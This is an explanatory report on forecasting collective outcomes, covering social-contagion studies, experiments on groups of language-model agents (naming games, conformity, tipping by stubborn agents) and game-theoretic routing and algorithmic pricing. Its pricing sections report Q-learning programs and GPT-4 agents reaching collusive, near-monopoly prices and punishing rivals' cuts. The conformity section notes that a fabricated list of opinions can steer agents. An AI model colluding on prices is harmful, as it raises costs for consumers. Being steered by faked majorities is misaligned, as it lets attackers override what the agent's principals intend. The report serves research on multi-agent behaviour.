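Music Lab was small and artificial, and a company with records of millions of past choices might hope to predict better. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues took 852 million tweets containing web links, posted by 51 million Twitter (now X) users in February 2015, and tried to predict how many times people would retweet each one. They used only information available before the first retweet, and they trained their statistical models on the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the last.

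They measured success with R², which is 1 minus the squared error of the forecasts divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect forecast scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The content of a tweet was almost useless, with an R² below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding how often people had retweeted that user before raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 on a subset of tweets with complete data. Forecasts based only on this retweet history did almost as well as forecasts based on all the information.

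These figures could reflect poor models or real luck, so Martin and colleagues simulated a network in which they knew everything. Each message spread from person to person with a fixed infectiousness, which stood for its quality. They ran 1,000 cascades from each combination of starting user and infectiousness to see how much the outcomes varied. When all messages were equally infectious, at a level that gave realistic cascade sizes, the best possible R² was 0.93. When infectiousness varied by just 15 percent between messages, the best possible R² fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew each message's infectiousness exactly. Martin and colleagues suggest this is because more infectious messages produce larger cascades, whose sizes vary more. Errors in estimating infectiousness lowered the best possible R² further.

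Martin and colleagues inferred that the practical limit on Twitter was probably not far above what they had achieved. The simulation makes this plausible, but the 15 percent was an illustrative figure, not an estimate from Twitter, so the actual limit is unknown. Their topic model was also crude by current standards. A modern language model might learn more from a tweet's content, but it still could not forecast the part of the outcome that varies between identical starts.

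In an earlier Twitter study that they discuss, by Eytan Bakshy and others, a model explained only about 34 percent of the variation in the size of individual cascades. But when the researchers compared predicted sizes with average actual sizes, R² was about 0.98. An advertiser could use such a model to predict quite accurately how far a thousand similar tweets would spread on average, though the prediction for any one of them would often be badly wrong.

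Researchers also generally predict a cascade much better after observing its first stage than from the start, because what is already popular tends to become more popular. These later forecasts help someone who can still respond, for instance by moving an advertising budget, but they do not help anyone decide whether to begin.

### Why outcomes look inevitable afterwards

Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, argues in *Everything Is Obvious* (2011) that because "history is only run once", people mistake what happened for what had to happen (quoted in *An Uncertain World III*, 2011). They then look for causes in the thing that succeeded. In a radio interview excerpted in *More Like the Mona Lisa than Everything Else*, Watts observed that people explain the Mona Lisa's fame by the painting's qualities, although many unknown paintings share them.

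People easily come up with such explanations, even for things that never happened. Scientific American's *The Anti-Predictor*, an interview about the book, recounts how the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld told readers that a study had found rural soldiers happier during the Second World War than soldiers from cities, when it had found the opposite. He expected readers to think the false finding obvious, since rural men were used to hard work and poor living conditions.

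Music Lab allows a fair test of Watts's argument. Someone who had seen only one world could have credited the winning song's success to its tune or to luck, with no way to tell how much each contributed. So the fact that history runs once gives us reason to distrust a confident explanation, but does not show that the outcome was unpredictable. Researchers needed eight worlds to show that it was unpredictable, and those worlds also showed that quality had some effect. Watts accepts that some things are predictable on average. He offered to bet $100 that a story about a boy wizard has a better chance of selling widely than a textbook on differential equations.

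Repeated worlds also allow a probabilistic forecast where a point forecast fails. A researcher who had watched all eight worlds could not have named the top song in a ninth, but could have estimated each song's chance of coming top from how often it had done so, and then tested those estimates on further worlds. Eight worlds are too few for precise estimates. If a song came top in two of them, its true chance could reasonably be anywhere from about 3 to 65 percent. If it came top in 200 of 800 worlds, the range would narrow to about 22 to 28 percent, but at 700 visitors per world this would take 560,000 people.

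## What groups of language-model agents settle on

Music Lab needed thousands of people to fill its worlds, but researchers can rerun a group of language-model agents a thousand times at little cost. In a simple enough game, they can also measure how an agent responds to every situation it might meet. They can then test whether those measurements are enough to predict the aggregate outcome.

### The naming game

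Researchers use the naming game to study how conventions arise. Two players each pick a name from the same list without conferring, and both do better if the names match. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 copies of a language model play this game. At each step, two randomly chosen copies each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy then saw what the other had picked.

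The prompt explained the rules, listed the agent's last five interactions and stated the player's goal, which was to collect as many points as possible. It did not mention that the agent belonged to a group. Nobody had asked for general agreement or wanted any particular letter to win.

Groups of agents settled on a single letter with all four models. Groups using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3 agreed within 15 rounds (a round has as many interactions as there are agents), while those using the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters. It is therefore a fairly safe pattern prediction that the agents will agree on some letter.

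It is harder to predict which letter a group will settle on. In the standard mathematical model of the game, players have no favourites and every letter wins equally often. In the experiments, some letters won far more often than others, and the winners differed between language models. This was partly because agents had favourites. When they could use the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with A, and A always won. But on the list of ten letters, which left out A, single agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no detectable bias in their first choices, and their groups still favoured certain letters. This is an example of *collective bias*, a group preference for one option that is stronger than its members' individual preferences, opposes them, or arises when they have none.

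### How unbiased agents produce a biased group

To find the source of this bias, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory picked M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. After one interaction, agents nearly always kept their letter if they had matched and switched if they had not. Across all the memories possible at that point, they picked M 48.7 percent of the time, and by the third interaction this had risen to 56.3 percent.

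The imbalance comes from how the model responds to particular histories. When an agent had picked M and met Q, then picked Q and met M, Llama 3.1 picked M next 84.8 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, a model that treated them alike would pick Q next 84.8 percent of the time, but Llama 3.1 did so only 45.1 percent of the time. This gives M a small advantage, which grows because later agents meet M and match on it more often, and agents keep using whatever has matched.

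With 10,000 trials, the true share of first choices for M could be as high as about 51.8 percent, so the agents may not have been perfectly neutral at the start. But a lean that small could hardly explain the gap between the two swapped histories. A developer who tested the model for favourite letters before release would have found none. That test would have been valid for first choices, but it could not have revealed the bias, because the histories that bring it out do not exist until agents have interacted.

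### What changes with the size of the group

Ashery's team later varied the number of agents in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They gave agents two words to choose from and repeated the game with eleven pairs that carry social meaning, such as "her" and "his". They tested Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

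An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five interactions can have 1,365 different memories, counting the empty one. For each memory, the researchers recorded how likely the model was to pick each word. The resulting table fully specifies how an agent responds in this game, so simulated agents could draw their choices from it without running the language model. This allowed simulations of groups of up to a million agents, according to a university statement by Quadir.

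The shortcut seems sound. In an earlier version of the paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared 64 entries with answers the model wrote out in full. Four differed at the 5 percent significance level, and chance alone would produce about three. They also compared simulated groups with live ones in three cases, and the results matched closely.

In groups of 24, interaction could amplify, create or reverse the agents' individual leanings. Individual Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups agreed on "Mexican" even more often. Individual agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African". Individual agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but their groups favoured "gay". The standard mathematical model, in which each player has a fixed lean that experience does not alter, would have predicted only the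 amplification.

Individual agents' initial leanings were not enough to predict even which word a group would settle on. Agents of all four models had nearly identical initial leanings between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

Size mattered as well. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a tester who tried pairs and groups of five would not have seen it. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose steadily:

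| Agents in the group | Runs that agreed on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

For every model and word pair, the outcome moved towards certainty as the group grew, but at very different group sizes. For Llama with "short" and "tall", two agents were enough to make the outcome certain, while for Qwen with "Black" and "White", some uncertainty remained until the group had about 10,000 members.

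In a small group, a few lucky matches can fill most of the agents' memories within a few rounds, and the group then settles on whichever word was lucky. In a large group, lucky streaks for the two words largely cancel out, so small imbalances in the response table have time to determine the result. A small group's outcome therefore depends on early chance matches, much as in Music Lab's worlds, while a large group settles on the same word almost every time. Adding agents makes it easier to forecast which word that will be for someone who has the table, but not for someone who has tested only a single agent, because the group may reliably settle on the word that agent would not choose.

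A few large groups never settled. Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", often went on using both words.

### A calculation for very large groups

Flint and colleagues also found a way to forecast the largest groups without simulating them. They used *mean-field theory*, a calculation in which each agent responds to the average of all the others. It is exact for some very large groups. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents that currently have memory *k*. Then

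d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The left side is how fast that share is changing. The term −*x*ₖ removes agents with memory *k* as they interact, since every interaction rewrites an agent's memory. The double sum adds the agents that arrive at memory *k*. An agent with memory *i* meets one with memory *j* at a rate *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the first agent then has memory *k*. These probabilities come from the response table. There is one equation for each of the 1,365 memories.

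The group has settled when, for every possible memory, as many agents gain it as lose it, which is the case when everyone has agreed on one word. The researchers then checked whether each agreement was stable, meaning that the group would return to it after a small disturbance. In most cases, either only agreement on the word that won in the simulations was stable, or agreement on either word was. Where both were stable, the winner depended on their *basins of attraction*, the sets of starting states that lead to each. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither agreement was stable, which explains why large groups kept using both words.

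The calculation produces a correct point forecast from a measured response rule. This supports the second of the four positions at the start of this report, that such a forecast is possible. But each model and each pair of words needs a new table, and the tables grow very quickly with the number of words. With ten words instead of two, an agent could have more than ten billion different memories. Nobody could measure the response to each one, so a forecaster would need a shorter description of how the agents behave.

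### Following the majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) gives such a description for a different kind of group, in which each agent sees what all the others think. In the experiments, 50 copies of a model each supported one of two opinions. At each step the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Agents had no memory, and there were no points to win. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, including gun control versus gun rights and pizza versus pasta.

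The group's current lean is

*m* = (*N*_A − *N*_B)/*N*,

where *N*_A and *N*_B are the numbers supporting each opinion and *N* is the total. It is +1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if they are evenly split. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent would choose A roughly followed the formula

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. The number β measures how strongly the majority influences an agent. At β = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either opinion, and at high values it nearly always joins the larger side. The number *h* is the agents' own bias, positive if it favours A. It can be read as the size of the opposing majority that would cancel that bias. For example, an agent with *h* = 0.1 is equally likely to choose either opinion when the group leans 0.1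 towards B, a split of 55 to 45.

Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others. They had already worked out when such a magnet can stay pointing against an outside field, and the result applies to the agents with little change.

### When a group can stay stuck against its own bias

Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The average choice of an agent that sees a lean of *m* is then *P*(*m*) − [1 − *P*(*m*)], which simplifies to tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. If this is higher than *m*, the group drifts towards A. If it is lower, the group drifts towards B. The drift stops where

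*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

Plotted against *m*, the left side is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the right side is the S-shaped curve. When *h* is positive, the agents favour A. If β is also 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line, so the two cross only once and the group ends up leaning towards A wherever it starts.

If β is greater than 1 and *h* is small, they cross three times. The group can settle at the highest crossing, where most agents support A, or at the lowest, where most support B. The middle crossing is a tipping point, so a group that starts just above it drifts up and one that starts just below it drifts down. The lowest crossing is a *metastable state*, which lasts a long time even though another state fits the agents' own leanings better.

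A larger *h* slides the curve to the left. The lowest crossing and the tipping point move towards each other until they meet and vanish, which leaves only the state where most agents support A. When they meet, the curve just touches the line, so its slope is also 1. The slope of the curve is β{1 − tanh²[β(*m* + *h*)]}, and at a crossing tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] is equal to *m*, so

β(1 − *m*²) = 1, which gives *m* = −√(1 − 1/β).

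Putting this back into *m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] and solving for *h* gives the largest bias at which the group can still get stuck:

*h*_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2 this boundary is about 0.27.

An example with invented numbers and a very large group shows how much depends on each quantity.

| β | *h* | Final lean from a start of −0.1 | Final lean from a start of −0.3 |
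|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | +0.97 | −0.93 |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.99 | +0.99 |
| 1.3 | 0.1 | +0.84 | +0.84 |

In the first row, a start of −0.1 means that 45 percent of agents support A. An agent that sees this split chooses A half the time, so support for A grows. A start of −0.3 means that 35 percent support A. An agent that sees this split chooses A only 31 percent of the time, so support shrinks. The tipping point is a lean of about −0.20, or 40 percent support. Both groups contain the same agents with the same bias towards A, but the first ends up almost entirely for A and the second almost entirely for B.

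In the second row, the bias is above the boundary of 0.27, and both groups end up supporting A regardless of where they started. The same happens in the third row, where the bias is back at 0.1 but the agents follow the majority less closely. Group size also matters, because in a group of 100 both starting points are only about five agents from the tipping point, and a run of chance choices could push either group across it.

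### How well the calculation fits real models

With Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the agents' starting opinions affected the outcome on one topic but not on another. When the agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved to the first. When they started with a lean of −0.4, towards "biological sex classification", some runs ended at that position and others at "gender self-identification". From −0.8, nearly all runs ended at "biological sex classification". Between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model's agents always chose renewable energy, however few of them supported it at the start. Agents running the smaller Llama 3.1 8B always moved to "gender self-identification", even from starts at which Gemma's agents stayed at "biological sex classification".

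De Marzo and colleagues then tested the boundary on 20 randomly drawn pairs for each of the nine models, running each pair ten times from a starting lean of 0.9 against the agents' bias. They report that the boundary correctly separated the pairs that stayed stuck from those that recovered, but they give no error rate. This was a fair test of the calculation, because β and *h* describe single answers and the test concerned whole groups. The share of all pairs on the side of the boundary where groups can get stuck was more than 60 percent for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini.

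The paper calls the stuck states "misaligned", meaning only that the group holds the opposite opinion from the one it would reach from an even split. The list also included cats and dogs, where no human value is at stake. Flint's team gives a similar warning about its own results, which compare a group with its members, not with what people want.

The forecasts also depend on how the prompt is worded. The researchers tried five versions, including one that presented the list as a survey and another that presented it as a group discussion. The S-shape held for all five, but β and *h* shifted enough to move some pairs across the boundary. Someone who measured an agent with one prompt and deployed it with another might therefore wrongly conclude that a group could not get stuck.

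### What the developer's intention contributes

Of the quantities in the formula, *h* is the closest to something a developer might intend. If a company trained its model to favour renewable energy, the model would probably be biased in that direction, and knowing the company's aim would help a forecaster guess the sign of *h*. But few developers can have had any intention about most of the 100 pairs, and a model can pick up leanings from its training text that nobody chose. Different models mostly had similar biases, especially within one company's family of models. De Marzo and colleagues attribute this to overlapping training data and similar aims in training.

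Even an exact value of *h* is not enough to predict the outcome, as the first and third rows of the illustration show. The forecaster also needs β, which specifications are unlikely to mention. Within a model family, β tends to be higher in larger models, though the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families tested. If this pattern continues, developers who make their models more capable may also unintentionally make groups of them easier to trap.

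The developer doesn't control the starting point either, since it depends on who deployed the agents and what the agents had seen before they met. A deployer or an attacker could also fake the starting point by showing an agent a made-up list of opinions, and the agent would respond as it would to a real majority.

### Tipping a group, and tipping it back

A group that has settled on an opinion can still change it if someone adds agents that never change theirs. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 such stubborn agents to 50 ordinary Gemma agents that favoured "gender self-identification". The group switched to "biological sex classification" and stayed there after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. In the renewable energy case, they added 225 stubborn agents. The group changed its opinion while these agents were present but returned to its original one after they were gone, because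 with that pair of opinions it had no other stable state.

The same equation, with the stubborn agents included in the lean that everyone sees, gives the number needed to turn a group. In the illustrative group with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, turning the group away from A, against its bias, takes about 28 stubborn agents for every 100 ordinary ones, and turning it back takes about 11. With no stubborn agents, the group keeps the opinion it was last pushed towards. Physicists call this dependence on past pressure *hysteresis*. Two groups with the same members and instructions can hold opposite opinions because one of them was pushed in the past, so a forecaster would need to know a group's history as well as its present membership.

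When the researchers varied the number of stubborn agents, the observed tipping points scattered around the calculated ones, but their averages closely matched the calculations. For some pairs, fewer than 10 stubborn agents per 100 were enough to tip the group.

The naming game also has tipping points, but they vary too much for any rule of thumb to be safe. After a group had long agreed on one letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other. The share needed to convert the group ranged from 2 percent in one case with Llama 3 to 67 percent in one with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it even when no such agents were added. Similar experiments with people had pointed to a threshold of about 25 percent, which would have been far too high for some of these groups and far too low for others.

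### Agreement among up to a thousand agents

A group can strongly favor one option without agreeing completely. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (published in *Science Advances* in 2026 under a slightly different title), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) asked how large a group can be and still reach full agreement. They used the same kind of experiment, but with options that gave the agents no reason to prefer one over another. This removes the bias *h* from the formula and leaves only β.

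If everyone in a group of *N* agents supports A, the formula implies that an agent asked again will still choose B with a probability of 1/(*e*^(2β) + 1), or roughly *e*^(−2β). If every agent were asked once more, about *N* × *e*^(−2β) of them would choose B. This number is below one only when β is greater than (ln *N*)/2, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. When β is lower, the time a group needs to agree grows exponentially with its size, so in practice a large group will never agree.

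In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents agreed completely in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. These limits are rough estimates, and the agreement time for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run.

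De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model the team tested "obeys the same mathematical law". But the 2024 preprint reports an exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities, so an untested model may not follow the law.

The studies seem to contradict each other on the effect of group size. Larger groups made the outcome more certain in the naming game, but made agreement less likely in this experiment. The agents had different information. In the naming game, an agent remembers its last five partners, whatever the size of the group, while here it reads a list that grows with every member. This difference does not explain why the 2026 study, which also used full lists, found that β stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents. That study tested other models, most of them newer, and the reason for its different result is unclear. For now, a forecaster should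 measure β at the size of group that will actually run.

### How far these results carry

The experiments leave out most of what agents do in real deployments. Nearly all of them offered a choice between two options, with no correct answer. The agents exchanged single words or read lists of opinions. They had no tools, no work to divide and nothing at stake except points in the naming game. Any agent could meet or observe any other, whereas real agents deal mostly with a few regular partners. Granovetter's model of crowds shows that such ties can matter a great deal.

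In the one partial test of richer communication so far, Flint and colleagues let agents add a short reason for each choice, and the groups still developed biases that grew stronger with group size. They had not yet established whether reversals also occur when agents give reasons. Simulated societies, in which agents hold longer conversations and play different roles, come closer to real use but make it harder to tell what caused an outcome.

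Most of the models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The naming-game studies used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The 2026 study of conformity included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen3 models, and it found the same S-shaped response, so the tendency to follow the majority persisted in these newer models. But the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum. The published curves therefore don't show whether more reasoning would lead a model to notice that a majority is no evidence for either side or to find reasons to join it.

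Perhaps the most important gap is that every group consisted of copies of one model. Ashery's and Flint's teams both name mixed groups as a next step. Existing measurements might already allow a forecast for mixed groups in these games. An agent in the conformity experiments sees only opinions beside random labels, so it cannot tell which model it is dealing with. A forecaster could therefore average the models' separate curves, weighted by each model's share of the group, and the result would be simple to test. This method would be much less reliable for the buying agents of three grocery firms, which might run on different models under private system prompts and respond differently to one another's messages.

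## Predicting outcomes from the goals of each party

Measuring how agents respond to one another takes a lot of work, but a forecaster can sometimes skip it. If a party's goal leaves it only one sensible choice, the forecaster can infer its response from the goal. Game theory turns this idea into a method. The forecaster lists the parties, their options, and what each party would gain or lose from every combination of choices. The forecaster then looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. If there is only one equilibrium and the parties can reach it, the method gives a single forecast from their intentions and starting conditions.

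### A new road that makes every trip longer

Dietrich Braess, a German mathematician, published the classic example in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city every morning, and each wants only the quickest trip. They can go through town A or town B. The stretch from the suburb to A takes *T*/100 minutes, where *T* is the number of drivers on it, and the stretch from A to the city always takes 45 minutes. The stretch from the suburb to B always takes 45 minutes, and the stretch from B to the city takes *T*/100. If 2,000 drivers take each route, every trip lasts 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. This is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched routes would have a slightly longer trip.

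The authorities then open a free link from A to B that takes no time to cross. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, the stretch to A takes 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes to B. From A, driving to the city through B takes at most 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes on the direct road. Every driver therefore goes through A and then B, and every trip takes 80 minutes. A lone driver who went back to an old route would need 85 minutes, according to *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from HEGL at Heidelberg University.

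Anyone with the map could have calculated the extra 15 minutes, even though no driver wanted them. The forecast is also unusually robust because a driver's best route does not depend on what the others do, so the forecaster does not need to know what drivers expect of one another.

### A limit on the damage

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved a limit on how much drivers can lose in this way. If delays are linear, meaning that each road takes a fixed time plus a multiple of its traffic, total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest total a central plan could achieve. In the example, the best plan sends 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each old route, for an average of about 64.7 minutes, so the equilibrium average cannot exceed about 86 minutes. The plan would need enforcement, because drivers on the link would take 45 minutes and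 the others 67.5, which would give the others good reason to switch.

The limit cannot be lower than 4/3, because a simpler network reaches it. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. If half of them took the first road instead, the average would fall to 45 minutes, which makes the ratio 60/45, or 4/3.

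The bound holds for linear networks of any shape, so someone can apply it without seeing the map. Trips may still be long, since the best plan may itself be slow. The bound also assumes that traffic has reached equilibrium and that each driver is a negligible part of it. It fails on roads that jam suddenly. If the second road took *x*¹⁰⁰ hours, everyone would still take it and spend an hour, although diverting 5 percent of drivers would cut the average to a little over three minutes. For such roads, Roughgarden and Tardos proved only a weaker guarantee, that total travel time is never worse than if a perfect planner had to route twice as much traffic.

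### Whether language-model agents get there

In the 4,000-driver example, a driver who departs from the equilibrium loses five minutes and so has a reason to return. In the version of the network used in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025), the driver loses no time, so a program that learns from its own results would have no reason to return. How agents learn can therefore affect the outcome even when the equilibrium is easy to calculate.

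In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), 18 GPT-4o agents played a small version of Braess's game for 40 rounds. In theory, all 18 should use the link added to the network. The researchers varied only how they described earlier rounds to the agents. Agents saw either a full transcript or a summary, either everyone's choices or only their own, and either their payoff or their regret, which is how much better they would have done on the best route.

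| What the agents saw of earlier rounds | Average number on the new link |
|---|---|
| Transcript, everyone's choices, payoff | 4.74 |
| Transcript, own choices, payoff | 8.25 |
| Summary, everyone's choices, payoff | 10.88 |
| Transcript, own choices, regret | 17.52 |
| Summary, own choices, regret | 17.71 |
| People in a 2009 laboratory experiment | 14.82 |

All the agents had the same goal and options and ran on the same model, yet some groups came close to the forecast and others were far from it. Agents that missed the equilibrium were not worse off, since the new link harms everyone when everyone uses it. Agents with summaries came closer to equilibrium and generally earned less.

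Goodyear and colleagues also ran the game without the link, where nine agents should take each route, and on average about nine did. But among agents with full transcripts, only about 15 percent took the less crowded route in a typical round. A forecaster who checked only the average would have judged the prediction a success.

Other agents have reached a stable outcome. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025) reports a simulation in which 40 agents chose between two routes each day for 20 days. All of them took the same route on the first day, then they spread out until both routes took equally long, and the travel times stayed equal after that.

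### Why the profit motive does not settle a price

Traffic is also easier to predict because, as Roughgarden and Tardos note, all equilibria in their model have the same total travel time, so predicting that total does not require knowing which equilibrium the drivers reach. When firms set prices repeatedly, the possible equilibria are not guaranteed to have the same outcome.

Suppose two firms each choose a high or a low price every day. If both choose high, each earns £10, and if both choose low, each earns £6. If only one chooses low, it earns £15 and its rival earns £2. On a single day, each firm earns more by choosing low whatever its rival does, so both choose low.

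When the firms compete every day indefinitely, each can charge the high price until the other undercuts it, then charge the low price permanently. Let δ be the value today of a pound of profit tomorrow. Keeping to the high price is worth 10/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). The first is at least as large whenever δ is 5/9 or more, so patient firms can keep prices high without communicating. But charging the low price every day is also an equilibrium, and if there were more prices to choose from, many of those in between could be equilibria. Both firms want profit in all of these equilibria, so knowing their goal does not help a forecaster predict which one will occur.

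In this example, the forecaster also knows every payoff, whereas real firms seldom know their rivals' costs, and outsiders know less. A firm that lets a learning program set its prices also does not calculate an equilibrium. Pricing programs are therefore a hard test of forecasts based on goals, and researchers have studied them more closely than most other interacting AI systems.

### How a Q-learning agent sets prices

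*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes simulated firms that set prices using Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each firm's program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell holds *Q*, an estimate of the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. In the basic experiment, two firms chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, so each table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

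After each period, the program updates the cell it has just used:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the price charged, π the profit earned and *s*′ the situation that follows. The last term is the highest value in the next situation's row. The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old estimates. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, a cell that held 6.00 would rise to 6.03 after a profit of 0.30 if the highest value in the next row was 6.20. The program charges random prices at first, to try them all, and then increasingly chooses the price with the highest value in the current row. Nothing in the rule refers to collusion, and a rival's last price is included only as part of the situation.

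### Collusion that nobody programmed

Calvano and colleagues measured the results by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit),

where the competitive profit is what each firm would earn at the equilibrium of a single period. A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the firms earn as much as if one owner controlled them all. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, two firms reached gains of 70 to 90 percent. At the settings the researchers studied most closely, the figure was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

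High prices might just mean that the programs had learned badly. To check this, the researchers waited until prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and then let both carry on. The rival cut its price in the next period, for example by about 13 percent from a starting price of 1.78. In most cases, both prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The punishment made the original cut unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time. The programs had apparently learned a milder form of the threat in the two-firm example.

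The researchers also removed the conditions that such threats need. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish anyone, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When the programs gave little weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), the gain dropped to 16 percent, and about 12 points of that could have come from the gaps between the 15 available prices. Theory had pointed to both results, so the programs' goals, together with some knowledge of their memory and the weight they gave to future profits, did predict where collusion would appear.

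Knowing the programs' goals was not enough to predict the exact outcome. The two programs were identical, but they ended up charging the same price as each other, period after period, in only about 28 percent of sessions. In those sessions the common price ranged from 1.62 to 1.97, compared with a cost of 1 and a competitive price of about 1.47. Nothing guaranteed that the programs would settle at all, and Calvano and colleagues had to run them to establish that nearly all did.

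### One change to the learning rule

A Q-learning program of this kind learns only about the price it has just charged, which economists call asynchronous learning. A synchronous learner also works out what it would have earned at every other price and updates its estimates for those prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, compared the two methods in programs that gave no weight to future profits. Synchronous learners arrived at competitive prices, while asynchronous learners could end up close to the monopoly price.

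The threat of future punishment cannot explain this, because these programs gave no weight to future profits. More likely, an asynchronous learner's estimates go out of date. It may have tried a low price only when its rival's price was also low, and so never have learned how much it could gain by undercutting a high one. The result seems to conflict with that of Calvano and colleagues, whose programs also ignored future profits and learned asynchronously but earned little more than the competitive profit. The two teams used different simulated markets, and the outcome evidently depends on such details.

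*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) found that building some simple economic reasoning into the asynchronous programs changed prices significantly. A firm's managers would have no reason to mention any of these design choices when asked what they wanted from their software.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines its effect in this real market. The stations had not announced when they adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred at about the time the software spread. Because stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, the researchers used adoption by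 a station's headquarters to predict adoption by the station itself.

A 2021 version of the study by Assad and colleagues reports that adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. According to the 2020 working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues, margins in two-station markets did not change if only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent if both did. This suggests that the software did more than help stations judge demand, which should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, write more cautiously that the software "may have softened competition".

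This is the best evidence that the laboratory findings carry over to real markets, but the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software and could not see what it did. It might have learned to punish price cuts, or followed a fixed rule such as matching the price at the station across the road.

### Language models as pricing agents

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in a market modelled closely on that of Calvano and colleagues. Each agent received both firms' prices for the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents could communicate only through their prices and were not told that the rival was a program.

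Every agent's top priority was to maximise its user's long-run profit. The researchers added one of two endings to the prompt. The first repeated that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran 21 sessions with each ending. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to considerably higher prices, with profits close to those of a monopoly. When asked, agents with the first prompt also knew that lower prices sell more, so the reminder added no new information.

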